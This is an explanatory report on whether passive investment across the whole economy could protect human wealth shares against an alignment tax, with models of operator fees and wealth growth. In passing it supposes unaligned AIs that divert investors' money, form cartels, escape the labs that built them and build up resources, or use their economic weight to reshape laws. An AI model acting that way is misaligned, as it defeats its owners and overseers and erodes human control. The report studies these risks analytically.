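# Passive capital ownership as an answer to the alignment tax

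## The alignment tax and the proposal to own rather than compete

Passive capital ownership is a proposed way for people to keep their share of the world's wealth once AI systems run most of the economy. People would hold investments across the whole economy, including firms whose AI managers have no interest in serving them, and live on the returns. This arrangement already exists on a small scale. A retired teacher with a pension owns small stakes in several thousand companies. She couldn't manage any of them, but each of her shares pays the same dividend as a billionaire's share in the same company.

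The proposal addresses a worry about competition. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people want, suspect that an aligned AI may be somewhat less productive than an unaligned one. If so, people who rely on aligned AI seem bound to lose ground, year after year, to rivals who use unaligned AI.

### The alignment tax

The extra burden of making an AI system aligned is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. The entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, counts extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance as parts of the tax. The tax could range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where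 aligning a system means losing all its performance.

Imagine two shops, each run by an AI. The careful AI asks its owner before it signs a large contract, refuses to mislead customers and keeps books that a person can follow. The ruthless AI does whatever makes the money grow fastest. If the ruthless shop earns £10 a year on every £100 invested and the careful shop earns £9, the alignment tax is one tenth. The tax τ is the fraction of the rival's gross return (the return before fees) that an AI loses by being made to serve its owner's intentions. If the rival earns R, the aligned AI earns (1 − τ)R.

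Part of the alignment tax comes from the owner's need to understand what an AI proposes. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no person can follow. The owner can either approve the design without understanding it or refuse and permanently give up all designs of that kind. A rival AI that has no owner to satisfy doesn't face this choice.

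Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the finished model worse at some task. A development tax is the money and labour spent on aligning it, which Leike guessed at 5–20% of the cost of GPT-3 in the case of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that the company trained to follow instructions. A time-to-deployment tax is delay. He proposed to measure the performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to catch up: if it has to write two answers and pick the better one every time, the tax is 100%. (That would be a τ of one half if computing were the only capital, since each unit of it would yield half as much.)

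Recurring costs matter most in the contest over wealth. A single development bill reduces an owner's fortune once, and afterwards it grows as fast as its rival's. A lower return puts the owner further behind every year, and the losses compound. With invented figures, two fortunes that start equal and grow at 10% and 9% a year would hold about 71% and 29% of their combined wealth after a century, and 99% and 1% after five centuries. Development costs can have the same effect if the work has to be repeated for every new generation of AI.

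Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch easily. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either. He granted that the products differed in other ways too.

The tax may not be positive. Leike reported that human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, because raw models aren't trained to be helpful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues more generally that the tax could be negative. But Leike's comparison left out the drawbacks of content restrictions, and it concerned models that answered questions, so it tells us little about systems that run companies for decades without oversight. If the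 tax is zero or negative, aligned AI can simply compete, so the ownership proposal is relevant only if τ stays above zero.

### Copying a rival, and buying a piece of one

In 2019, Christiano also described a condition under which people would have little to fear from competition, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. *Aligned owners* are people who hold wealth and want it to serve human ends, along with the AIs acting for them. An *unaligned AI* is one that pursues goals its owners or investors don't share. Suppose aligned owners control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. Under the assumption, the aligned owners can copy any plan the AI follows to gain influence. They divide their holdings into 99 blocks, each as large as the AI's holdings, and use every block to carry out the AI's plan. No block has an advantage over any other, so the aligned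 owners can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. They might do better, since their 99 blocks can also work together against the AI.

This reasoning holds even though the two sides ultimately want different things, because the plan is to gain *flexible* influence, which, like money, is useful for almost any purpose. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* reverses the burden of proof by arguing that humanity starts with all the power, presumably doesn't want to give it up, and so can lose it only by making a mistake.

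The assumption holds only if aligned AI is as good as unaligned AI, and a positive alignment tax means it isn't. The 99 blocks can copy the rival's plan, but each carries it out with an AI that earns £9 where the rival's earns £10, so the rival's 1% share begins to grow. They can't copy some plans at all. If an aligned AI may act only on reasons its owner can assess, it can't use a plan too subtle for anyone to assess.

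The ownership proposal tries to avoid this problem by having an aligned owner buy shares in a rival's business instead of running a slower copy of it. Someone with an equal stake in all three image generators would have had little reason to care which one won. The proposal depends on separating two roles that the 99 blocks combined. The *operator* runs capital day to day. A *passive owner* holds claims on capital that others run and doesn't try to beat the market. An aligned owner who turns passive leaves the operating to whoever does it best and hopes to earn the same return as other investors. The alignment tax applies only to capital that aligned AI operates, so it no longer applies to hers.

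### Where the proposal comes from

The oldest piece is a model of Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*. Today's resources produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls a resource controls what it produces. If every holder reinvests everything, all holdings grow by the same factor, G, in each period. A holder with wealth wᵢ out of a world total W then has a share of Gwᵢ/GW, which is wᵢ/W, the share he started with. The world can grow a thousandfold and a holder of 1% still has 1%. (Holders who spend fall behind those who save.)

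Christiano called this model naïve and "empirically untenable" as an account of the world so far, mainly because people have always been the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation. Children don't reliably share their parents' values, most income goes to wages, states tax and redistribute fortunes, and owners die and must trust heirs or managers. Machine intelligence could undo most of this, because people can own machines and perhaps choose the machines' values, and a machine that manages a fortune never has to retire. He therefore found it plausible, though far from certain, that wealth shares would stop changing soon after human-level AI arrived.

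Christiano's model has no alignment tax, because each holder has machines that share his values and work as well as anybody's. Its reasoning is close to strategy-stealing and isn't yet passive ownership, but his answer to one objection contains the step that the ownership proposal depends on. If some of what an owner produces goes to other people by luck, being one of those people becomes more profitable, and in a world of machine workers a "random person" is one more kind of capital that an investor can buy. An owner with x% of everything therefore also owns x% of whoever receives the windfalls. The ownership proposal applies the same reasoning to a more productive rival, with the investor buying a share of the rival.

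Other writers have described humanity as a class of investors. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano expected that in the optimistic case people would receive wealth mainly by owning some of the machines. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcast host Daniel Filan described a future in which AIs do basically all the work while people own some land or some corporations and live off the proceeds, and Assadi confirmed that he had this in mind. The AIs in that version have their own property rights, so people would own assets in an economy of AIs without owning the AIs.

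*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) gives the fullest description of passive ownership as a safeguard, but argues against it. It compares humanity's prospects to those of the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when factories and railways needed enormous investment, yet within two centuries they were a minor force. A reader replied in the comments with the strategy-stealing argument that, if aligned AI were fully competitive, the right comparison would be an aristocracy with X% of the capital and the loyalty of X% of the industrialists and X% of the workers. That is a good reply if the alignment tax is zero. If the tax is positive, the loyal industrialists are worse at their jobs than their rivals, and the aristocrats need to own shares in the rivals'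 railways.

Tom Davidson came closest to the full proposal in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on a paper about how people might lose influence without any AI seizing power. He accepted that wages would vanish, but thought people would still own capital and superhuman AI could invest the income for them unless misaligned AI sabotaged the effort. He expected a small fraction of people to own most of the capital, so "humanity's share" could belong to very few. Later in the notes, he tried to build the strongest case against his own view and imagined a world where misaligned AI has the competitive edge. Some sensible people there invest in the stock market despite their unease about the AI that earns their returns, and they keep their share for a time. They are a shrinking minority, because most people stop caring who controls the future.

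The last piece comes from an argument about inequality between people. The No Set Gauge essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warned of a static society with a permanent ruling caste. As Scott Alexander summarised its reasoning in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can rise by effort. Everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone earns the same rate of return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly where it was. Both writers treated these fixed shares of wealth as a danger, but they are good news for someone worried about losing ground to unaligned AI. Alexander had doubts about the forecast, partly because voters might tax the fortunes away or AI might upend property altogether. He thought index funds, which hold a little of everything, were a safer investment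 than trying to pick the winners.

### The argument in six premises

None of these writers makes the full argument from ownership to influence. Their combined argument needs six premises. The first five are meant to show that an owner's *wealth share* (her fraction of all wealth) stays steady, and the sixth that this share gives her influence over the future.

1. **Equal claims earn equal returns, whoever operates the capital.** A pound in the market earns the market return, meaning the return on the total stock of investable capital for a given level of risk. It earns this for a person as it does for an AI, and the investor need not be any good at running things.

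2. **Operators do not keep the surplus.** Suppose the ruthless AI earns £10 where the careful one earns £9, and charges £1 for its trouble. Its investors are then no better off than the careful shop's owner, and the AI has £1 to invest on its own account. Millidge expected leaks of this sort to let AIs build up fortunes even if people began with all the capital.

3. **Owners can buy claims on the whole economy.** Most of the growth in a technological revolution may come from new firms that outsiders can't yet invest in. Some resources, such as those in space, have no owner now and may go to whoever arrives first.

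4. **Owners reinvest and bear risk as their rivals do.** People eat, give money away and lose their nerve in crashes. An unaligned AI might do none of these things.

5. **Operators and the law honour the claims.** An operator could divert investors' money to its own ends, which is a form of the sabotage that Davidson set aside. A government could tax or confiscate it, or stop enforcing the claims.

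6. **A wealth share carries a like share of influence.** Christiano imagined firms that manage themselves and pursue goals no human holds, and took PepsiCo as his example. A firm like that could pay its shareholders every penny it owed them and still use its weight to change laws and shape other organisations to suit itself.

None of the six premises refers to the size of the tax. If all of them hold, a passive owner keeps her share whether τ is 1% or 90%, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal. The size of the tax can still matter to the second premise, since an operator with a larger advantage has more surplus to keep. It also matters to the fifth and sixth, because a larger tax gives every aligned owner a stronger reason to move her capital to unaligned operators. If they all did, those operators would run nearly everything that people own.

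## Why the return on capital need not depend on who runs it

The first of the six premises is that equal claims earn equal returns, whoever operates the capital. A share is a right to a fixed fraction of what a company pays out, so it pays the same to every holder. An investor's return is the payout plus any rise in the share's price, as a percentage of what she paid. Two investors can therefore earn different returns on the same share over the same period only if they paid different prices for it.

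### The law of one price

Competition between traders tends to stop one buyer from paying more than another. The *law of one price* is the principle that identical goods have identical prices. If an ounce of gold cost more in Zurich than in London, traders would buy it in London and sell it in Zurich until the gap closed. Economists call this arbitrage. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, point out that the law can hold even if some investors aren't sensible. Some people might decide that a company's odd-numbered shares were better than its even-numbered ones, but the two prices would stay equal as long as investors with enough money recognized that the shares were identical.

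The same pressure acts, more loosely, on different companies that are equally risky. Suppose the ruthless shop and the careful shop each have £100 of equipment. The ruthless shop pays out £10 a year and the careful shop £9, while similar investments elsewhere yield 10%. Nobody will pay £100 for the careful shop, so its price falls to £90, at which £9 a year is a 10% return. Whoever owned it before the price fell has lost £10, but a new buyer earns the same return from either shop.

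If similar investments yield only 9%, the careful shop is worth £100 and the price of the ruthless shop rises to about £111. The extra £11 goes to whoever already owned the ruthless shop. Someone who buys it after investors have noticed its advantage earns the ordinary 9%. A passive owner who held a slice of both shops from the start would have received her share of the gain.

Prices in real markets violate the law of one price surprisingly often. Royal Dutch and Shell shares were claims on the same oil group, which split its cash 60–40 between them, so Royal Dutch should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. Lamont and Thaler report that it was underpriced by 30% in 1981 and overpriced by more than 15% in 1996. In 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its Palm division to the public and planned to give its own shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.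 Palm closed its first day at $95 and 3Com at $82, even though the holder of each 3Com share was due to receive about $145 worth of Palm. Investors were therefore valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with cash in the bank, at minus $63 a share.

Arbitrage failed in the Palm case because traders couldn't borrow enough Palm shares to bet against them. Betting against Royal Dutch was easy, but the gap could widen before it closed. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had $2.3 billion in this trade in 1998, when gaps of this kind widened and pushed it into distress. *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) reports that violations are still common. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC, for example, sell for substantially different prices in Taiwan and New York.

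Wrong prices do little harm to a passive owner who already holds everything, because her payouts don't depend on them. Someone with 1% of Royal Dutch and 1% of Shell received 1% of the group's payouts, however the two shares were priced. She could lose from the mispricing only when she bought or sold. But the S&P 500 index of large US-listed companies included Royal Dutch and not Shell, so funds that tracked it had to buy the more expensive of the two.

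### Equal returns for equal risk

Two investments with the same average payout have different prices if one is riskier. Most investors dislike risk and pay less for the risky one, so its average return is higher. Fama and French (2004), in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model*, set out the best-known formula for this:

expected return = risk-free rate + β × (expected market return − risk-free rate)

Beta (β) measures how strongly an investment's return moves with the market's. If the risk-free rate is 2% and the market returns 10% on average, an investment with a β of 1 should earn 10% and one with a β of 0.5 should earn 6%. This calculation doesn't depend on who owns or manages the investment. A good manager raises the payouts, but buyers then bid up the price, so their expected return should stay the same.

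The formula fits the evidence badly. Fama and French sorted US shares by beta and compared predicted with actual returns from 1928 to 2003. The group with the lowest betas earned 11.1% a year against a predicted 8.3%, while the group with the highest earned 13.7% against a predicted 16.8%. Shares that were cheap relative to the company's accounts also did far better than their betas predicted. Fama and French concluded that these failures probably invalidate most practical uses of the model.

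I don't think the failures damage the first premise much. They show that beta is a poor guide to which investments pay more, but any kind of investor could have bought the cheap shares and earned the same high return. The premise needs only the weaker claim that an investment's return doesn't depend on who holds it.

The premise still has a limit, because an owner can expect the market return only if she bears the market's risk. Suppose a cautious aligned owner keeps all her money in investments that earn 6%, while an unaligned AI holds the whole market and earns 10%. On average, she falls behind as fast as she would under an alignment tax of 40%.

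### Owners who want different things

A company with many shareholders needs an instruction they can all accept, even though they may have little in common. They might include a retired teacher who wants income now and an AI investor content to wait a thousand years.

In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) showed why this need not matter. He imagined a landowner who could use a plot as a farm, a forest or a mine. The farm yields $450 a year for ever. The forest yields nothing for two years and then a growing income that levels off at $500 a year. The mine yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it runs out after ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, the farm is worth $9,000 today, the forest $8,820 and the mine $9,110.

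An owner who wants a steady income like the farm's should still choose the mine, because he can lend out most of the early proceeds and live on $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than the farm would give him. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of income should also choose the mine, because he can copy that pattern by lending and end up with more than the forest would have paid.

Under the Fisher separation theorem, an owner can decide how to use capital without considering when he wants to spend the proceeds. Thousands of shareholders with different spending plans can therefore all instruct a manager to make the company as valuable as possible. They don't have to run the company themselves or find a manager who shares their tastes.

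The same reasoning applies to how owners spend the money. Econlib (2019) illustrates it with the investor Kevin O'Leary, who objected to chief executives giving company money to their favourite charities. He wanted them to deliver the profits and let him choose his own charities. By this logic, a person who wants to fund hospitals and an AI that wants to fill the desert with telescopes would both prefer the company that pays out most.

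Fisher assumed that anyone could borrow or lend any amount at one rate without risk, and he called this assumption "violent". Someone who owns only a young forest and can't borrow against it must sell some of it or starve, however valuable it will be one day. The theorem also describes what owners should want from a manager, but doesn't guarantee that the manager will do it. It applies only to owners whose sole interest in a company is financial. O'Leary can give his dividends to another charity, but a shareholder whose company lobbies for laws that harm her may be unable to undo the harm with her dividend.

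### A model with two operators

This reference uses its own model, with illustrative figures. Aligned owners hold 99% of all wealth and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The rival operator earns a gross return of A and the aligned operator earns (1 − τ)A, where τ is the alignment tax. Everyone reinvests everything, and growth compounds continuously.

In case one, each owner must use its own operator. The AI's wealth grows at the rate A and the aligned owners' wealth at (1 − τ)A, so the ratio between them shrinks at the rate τA. It starts at 99 and reaches 1 after t years, where

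t = ln 99 / (τA)

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. If A is 10% a year and τ is 10%, the gap is one percentage point a year and the 99-to-1 lead is gone in about 460 years. If A is 100% a year and τ is still 10%, the lead is gone in about 46 years. The loss is slow at first. With the one-point gap, the aligned owners still have 91% of all wealth after 230 years, but only 9% after 690.

Faster growth brings the date of equality closer without changing how much growth has to happen first. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the aligned owners' wealth has multiplied by the time the AI catches up, and this factor is the same for any A.

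| Alignment tax τ | Years until equal, A = 10% | Years until equal, A = 100% | Growth of aligned wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 460 | 46 | about 10¹⁸ times |
| 25% | 184 | 18 | about a million times |
| 50% | 92 | 9 | 99 times |
| 90% | 51 | 5 | 1.7 times |

Even if aligned owners do compete, a tax of 10% wouldn't erase a 99-to-1 lead until they had become a billion billion times richer. An economy would probably reach physical limits long before that, so the lead is fairly safe against a small tax, though not against a tax of 50%.

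Xu's *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* reached a similar view about an AI that escapes from the company that built it. The company would start with between 100 and a million times the AI's resources, so the tax would have to be very large for the AI to catch up by growth alone. Xu compared the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if his fortune doubled every year relative to the fund's, he would need 13 years to catch up. If his annual return were one percentage point higher than the fund's, he would need about 920 years.

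But Xu also argued that money is a poor measure of the starting gap. An employee who knows the fund's trading strategies might leave with something worth closer to 10% of the fund than 0.01%, and an escaped AI is itself the company's most valuable product. An AI that started with 10% of all wealth would need about 220 years to match everyone else's combined wealth if its return were one percentage point a year higher than theirs.

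In case two, there is an open capital market. Many operators are as good as the rival, they compete for investors' money, and each can take on more capital without any fall in its return. With A at 10%, the aligned operator can pay an aligned owner at most 9%, while a rival operator can pay her up to 10%. If one rival operator keeps half a point for itself, another will offer her slightly more, so competition pushes the offers up to 10%, and owners of every kind move their capital to the rival operators. All wealth then grows at the rate A, and the aligned owners keep their 99% share. The alignment tax no longer reduces their return, because aligned AI no longer operates any of the capital.

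An aligned owner might still want aligned AI to run some of her capital, such as the systems that advise her or guard her property. If she leaves a fraction x of her wealth with aligned operators, the gap is xτA. If x is one tenth and the other figures are unchanged, the 460 years in case one become 4,600.

Case two depends on five assumptions:

- Many operators compete, so none of them can keep the surplus.
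- There is no limit on the capital each operator can absorb. If the better operators could use only a tenth of the world's capital, most of it would stay with aligned operators, and new money would earn 9% wherever it went.
- Owners can enforce their claims. An expected loss of one point a year to theft or confiscation would bring back the whole gap of case one.
- Everyone can buy the same investments on the same terms.
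- Everyone reinvests the same fraction of their returns.

The last two assumptions also appear in Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. Inequality would settle at a fixed, very high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell doubts that people will save equally or earn equal returns. Some investments have fixed costs, such as investigating a private company, that only large investors find worth paying.

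Unequal access to markets can be expensive. Lamont and Thaler describe the Indian technology company Infosys, whose shares traded in Bombay and, as certificates, in New York. Official barriers kept Americans from buying in Bombay. In March 2000, the New York price was 136% higher, so an American got less than half as much of the company for each dollar as an Indian did. If a government or an exchange restricted people in this way but not AIs, people would fall behind AIs in wealth even without an alignment tax.

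### Rivals who are better at trading

An unaligned AI might also be a better investor, able to spot winning companies before anyone else. The passive owner has some protection from this too. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides the investors in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its value, so if a company makes up 3% of the market, they put 3% of their money into it. All other investors are active.

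Suppose passive investors hold £60 of a £100 market and active investors hold £40. The market rises by 10%, to £110. The passive investors still own the same share of every asset, so they have £66. That leaves £44 for the active investors, who as a group have also earned 10%. One active investor can beat the market only if other active investors fall short of it by the same total amount. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so their average return after costs is lower than that of passive investors.

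An AI that trades very well therefore grows rich at the expense of other active investors, and a passive owner's share of the market does not change.

Sharpe's proof covers a fixed set of securities, and he set new listings aside in a footnote. Pedersen (2018) showed in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that an investor who bought every listed US share in 1926 and never traded again would have seen her fraction of the market fall to about 60% of its original size within ten years, because companies kept issuing shares that she didn't buy. To remain passive in Sharpe's sense, she has to keep trading, and active investors can profit from her trades. For instance, when a company is about to join an index, they buy its shares first and sell them to the index funds at a higher price. Pedersen cites an estimate that this costs S&P 500 investors at least 0.21–0.28% a year.

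A cost of that size is trivial to a pensioner, but it matters if a single rival collects all of it. Suppose passive aligned owners hold 99% of all wealth and lose 0.2% of theirs each year to an unaligned AI that is the only active investor. At first the AI earns almost 20 percentage points a year more than the market. The aligned owners' share of wealth falls to 50% in about 340 years, sooner than in case one with a 10% tax.

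The true cost could be lower, since an owner of the whole market doesn't need to trade when a company joins an index. It could also be higher. Pedersen expects it to grow as more investors become passive, because somebody has to judge what new shares are worth. If nobody did, any company could sell shares at any price, and investors would eventually lose confidence and leave. Aligned owners would probably do better to pay for some of this judging themselves than to leave it all to their rivals.

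### The market is larger than the stock market

Sharpe's arithmetic works for any market, so the choice of market matters. Someone who holds the S&P 500 passively keeps her share of the S&P 500. To earn the market return and keep her share of all wealth, she needs the *market portfolio*, which contains every investable asset in proportion to its value. If AI companies bid up the price of land and power stations, someone who holds only listed shares misses the part of the gain that goes to owners other than listed companies.

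Listed shares are a smaller part of the world's capital than many people assume. *The Risk and Reward of Investing* (2024) valued the global market portfolio at $150 trillion and the S&P 500, which researchers often use as a substitute for it, at $32 trillion. The larger figure includes bonds, commercial property and private equity. State Street Global Advisors' *Global Market Portfolio 2024* (2024) put the total at $175 trillion, of which shares made up 44.8%. A wider count summarised by Alpha Architect (2018) added homes and private businesses and reached $532 trillion for 2016, 42% of it in non-financial assets.

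Nobody knows the exact contents of the market portfolio. Roll (1977) argued that this made theories like the capital asset pricing model very hard to test, since researchers who disagree about what belongs in the market can't agree on the results. Human capital, the value of people's future earnings, is one of the hardest items to include because investors can't buy shares in a stranger's career. Automation might make this gap smaller, because a machine that does the stranger's job has an owner who can sell shares in it.

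Private companies are a harder gap to close. As Pedersen notes, an investor can't demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as everyone else, so nobody can hold private markets passively in Sharpe's sense. By Trammell's figures, private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

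## Who keeps the surplus from a better operator

The two-operator model assumes that competition stops a rival operator from keeping anything for itself. The second premise holds only if this is at least roughly true. If the ruthless AI keeps £1 of every £10 it earns, its investors all still earn the same return, but the AI's own fortune grows faster than theirs.

### The halving rule

The *operator's cut* φ is the part of the gross return that the operator keeps as fee, wage or profit. In this example φ is 10%. A passive owner's wealth grows at (1 − φ)A instead of A. If the operators are unaligned AIs that reinvest everything they keep, no money leaves the economy and total wealth still grows at A. After t years, the passive owners' share of wealth is their starting share multiplied by

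exp(−φAt)

The share therefore halves each time total wealth doubles 1/φ times. This rule and the other calculations with φ are this report's own.

| Operator's cut φ | Doublings of total wealth before the share halves | Growth of total wealth by then | Years, A = 10% | Years, A = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 10³⁰ times | 693 | 69 |
| 5% | 20 | about a million times | 139 | 14 |
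| 10% | 10 | about a thousand times | 69 | 7 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 times | 28 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 times | 14 | 1.4 |

Fund managers usually quote their fees as a fraction of the money invested, while φ is a fraction of the return, so a large cut can look small. If the investments earn 10% a year, a 1% yearly fee is a φ of 10%.

The rule describes the worst case. A manager who spends his fee doesn't build up wealth from it, and a fee paid to a person or an aligned AI stays among the aligned owners. As a group, aligned owners lose ground only through the part of the fees that unaligned AIs save.

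### The ceiling on the cut

An owner who dislikes an unaligned operator's fee can go back to an aligned operator, which works for her and needs no fee. The aligned operator pays her (1 − τ)A, where τ is the alignment tax, and the unaligned one pays her (1 − φ)A, where φ is the fee. If φ is larger than τ, she earns more from the aligned operator and moves her money there, so the fee can't stay above the alignment tax for long.

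Competition among unaligned operators determines how large the operator's cut is, between zero and τ. If only one AI can earn £10 on £100, it can offer investors £9.01 and keep 99p. If a second AI can also earn £10, competition reduces the cut to almost nothing for both. If the second can earn only £9.80, the better one can keep just under 20p.

The two AIs could also agree not to outbid each other, which would push the cut back up to 99p. Copies of one AI should compete fiercely, since none has an advantage over the others, but they might find it easy to form a cartel. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge expects companies created by AIs to coordinate with each other better than human companies do.

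The ceiling depends on how well the aligned alternative performs. If owners give all their capital to unaligned operators and nobody keeps improving the aligned ones, τ will grow and the ceiling will rise with it. Owners therefore have a reason to keep some aligned operators in business even at a lower return.

When the operator's cut reaches the ceiling, the fee takes as much from the owner as the alignment tax would, leaving her £9 on her £100 either way. But the fee is much worse for her share of wealth, because it adds to the operator's wealth. Suppose the world's wealth is £100, of which an unaligned AI owns £1. If each side runs its own capital, the AI earns 10p in the first year. If it also runs the aligned owners' £99 and keeps a tenth of the return, it collects another 99p, so its income is about eleven times as large.

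When A, τ and φ are all 10%, aligned owners' share of all wealth falls from 99% to 50% in about 68 years if they pay the fee, and in 460 years if they compete.

Passive ownership protects an owner's share better than competing only if the cut φ is far below the tax τ. Passive owners' share falls from 99% to 50% when φAt reaches ln 1.98, and competing owners' share does when τAt reaches ln 99. Both shares reach 50% at the same time if φ is about 15% of τ. If the tax is 10%, an owner who wants aligned owners to hold at least half of the world's wealth for as long as possible should accept a cut of up to 1.5% and compete if the cut is higher.

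A single owner has little reason to hold out for such a low cut. At a cut of 5%, an unaligned operator pays her £9.50 while an aligned one pays £9, and her own fees add almost nothing to the AIs' fortunes. If all aligned owners accept that offer, they will be richer in pounds than if they had competed, but after a century they will have 60% of the world's wealth instead of 97%.

### What skilled fund managers earn

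Human fund managers show how an operator can keep a cut despite strong competition. A mutual fund pools many people's money and pays a manager to invest it. Investors pour money into funds that have just done well, although those funds rarely go on beating the market. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that this pattern would appear if managers were skilled and investors were sensible, though many researchers had concluded from it that the good results were luck.

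Their explanation depends on the size of the fund. A manager has a limited number of good ideas, and large trades move prices against her, so her advantage shrinks as the fund grows. Suppose she can beat the market by 6 percentage points on her first few pounds, and her average advantage falls by one point for every £100 million she runs. With £300 million she beats the market by 3 points, which is £9 million a year. A fund of £200 million or £400 million would produce only £8 million. She runs £300 million, charges a 3% fee and collects the whole £9 million. Her investors earn the market return, and they stay because no other fund offers them more.

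Regulating the fee wouldn't help investors. If the manager had to charge 1.5%, new money would arrive until the fund reached £600 million. She would put the extra £300 million in an index fund and still collect £9 million in fees.

Berk and Green write that the gains "flow through to the managers who create them". The managers get them because skill is scarce and investors' money isn't. In such a market, the first premise of the ownership argument holds but the second fails, because every investor earns the market return while the operators grow richer faster.

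The evidence for this account is fairly good, though the size of the managers' skill is uncertain. Berk and Green fitted their 2004 model to the survival of US funds between 1969 and 1999 and to how money followed performance. They estimated that about 80% of managers could earn more than their fee on the first dollar they managed, but they chose the figures for skill by eye. In *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year from the markets. Differences in skill lasted for up to ten years, and the better funds collected more in total fees. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) argues that Berk and Green's model goes wrong when gains or losses on investments push a fund away from its best size, and he proposes a different model of how investors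 learn about skill.

A fund manager takes her gains from other traders, while a better AI operator would produce more goods. Berk and Green's reasoning about fund managers still applies to the operator, because they borrowed it from the theory of how companies raise money. In that theory, a company with an excellent project pays its new investors the ordinary return, and the gain goes to whoever had the rare ability to find the project.

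Limits on size could also protect an AI operator's cut when many operators compete. If the unaligned operators together can use only a tenth of the world's capital, most owners can get no more than 9% elsewhere. An unaligned operator can then attract all the capital it can use by offering slightly more than 9%, and keep nearly the whole surplus. The same limit reduces the damage, because the operators collect their cut on only a tenth of the capital. With A and τ both at 10%, the aligned owners' share halves in about 690 years instead of 69.

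This kind of limit lasts only while good operators are scarce. Nobody can copy a talented fund manager, but anyone who has an AI's software and enough hardware can run another copy of it. If copying is easy, new operators can manage the rest of the world's capital, and competition among them can eliminate the operator's cut. If one company controls the software, it can limit the copies and charge for each one, so the surplus goes to the software's owner.

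### Who owns the AI

A passive owner can buy shares in such a company. If she owns 1% of every operator as well as 1% of everything else, she pays her part of the fees and gets 1% of all fees back, so the fees no longer reduce her share. She can't do this if an operator owns itself, because it has no shares to sell.

Capital alone doesn't preserve a share of the world's income today, mainly because human workers own themselves and earn wages. Christiano noted in 2014 that someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world product, because about 70% of world product goes to wages. If machines did all the work and people owned the machines, 1% of the capital would bring in about 1% of world product. But if self-owning AIs replaced human workers, received the same 70% and saved all of it, φ would be 70%, and the owners' share would halve in less than one and a half doublings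 of total wealth.

There is some evidence that income moves from workers to owners of capital when machines take over tasks. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that automation raises the return on wealth. In many standard models it does so only briefly, because savers respond to a higher return by supplying more capital until the return falls back to its old level. In their model, families sometimes lose or spend a whole fortune and have to start again from their wages. The economy therefore needs a permanently higher return to persuade people to build up the extra capital that automation uses:

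r = ρ + pσα

Automation raises capital's share of income after depreciation, and the return on wealth rises with it. Moll and colleagues give a numerical example based on the United States, in which capital's share before depreciation rises from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014. The return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, output grows by 11% and the average wage ends up about 1% lower. They also estimate that the actual return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though the return on government bonds has fallen.

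These results suggest that ordinary owners receive some of the gains from new machines. They can't show that operators would keep little of those gains, because in the model people own all the machines and no operator takes any of the return. A higher return also benefits every investor equally, including an unaligned AI, so it makes people richer without protecting their share of wealth.

The return might even fall. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI makes households productive enough to save much more, and the extra capital lowers the return on investment. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so its owners need a higher return to cover the loss of value. According to the same essay, a rising capital share could settle at 60% or 70%,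 with workers receiving the rest. Those wages belong to the aligned side if the workers are people, but if they are AIs that own themselves, whatever they save adds to φ.

### What a self-owning AI could save

*Consider granting AIs freedom* describes the option of giving AIs that ask for autonomy many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. How fast such AIs closed the wealth gap with human owners would depend on how much they could earn beyond their running costs.

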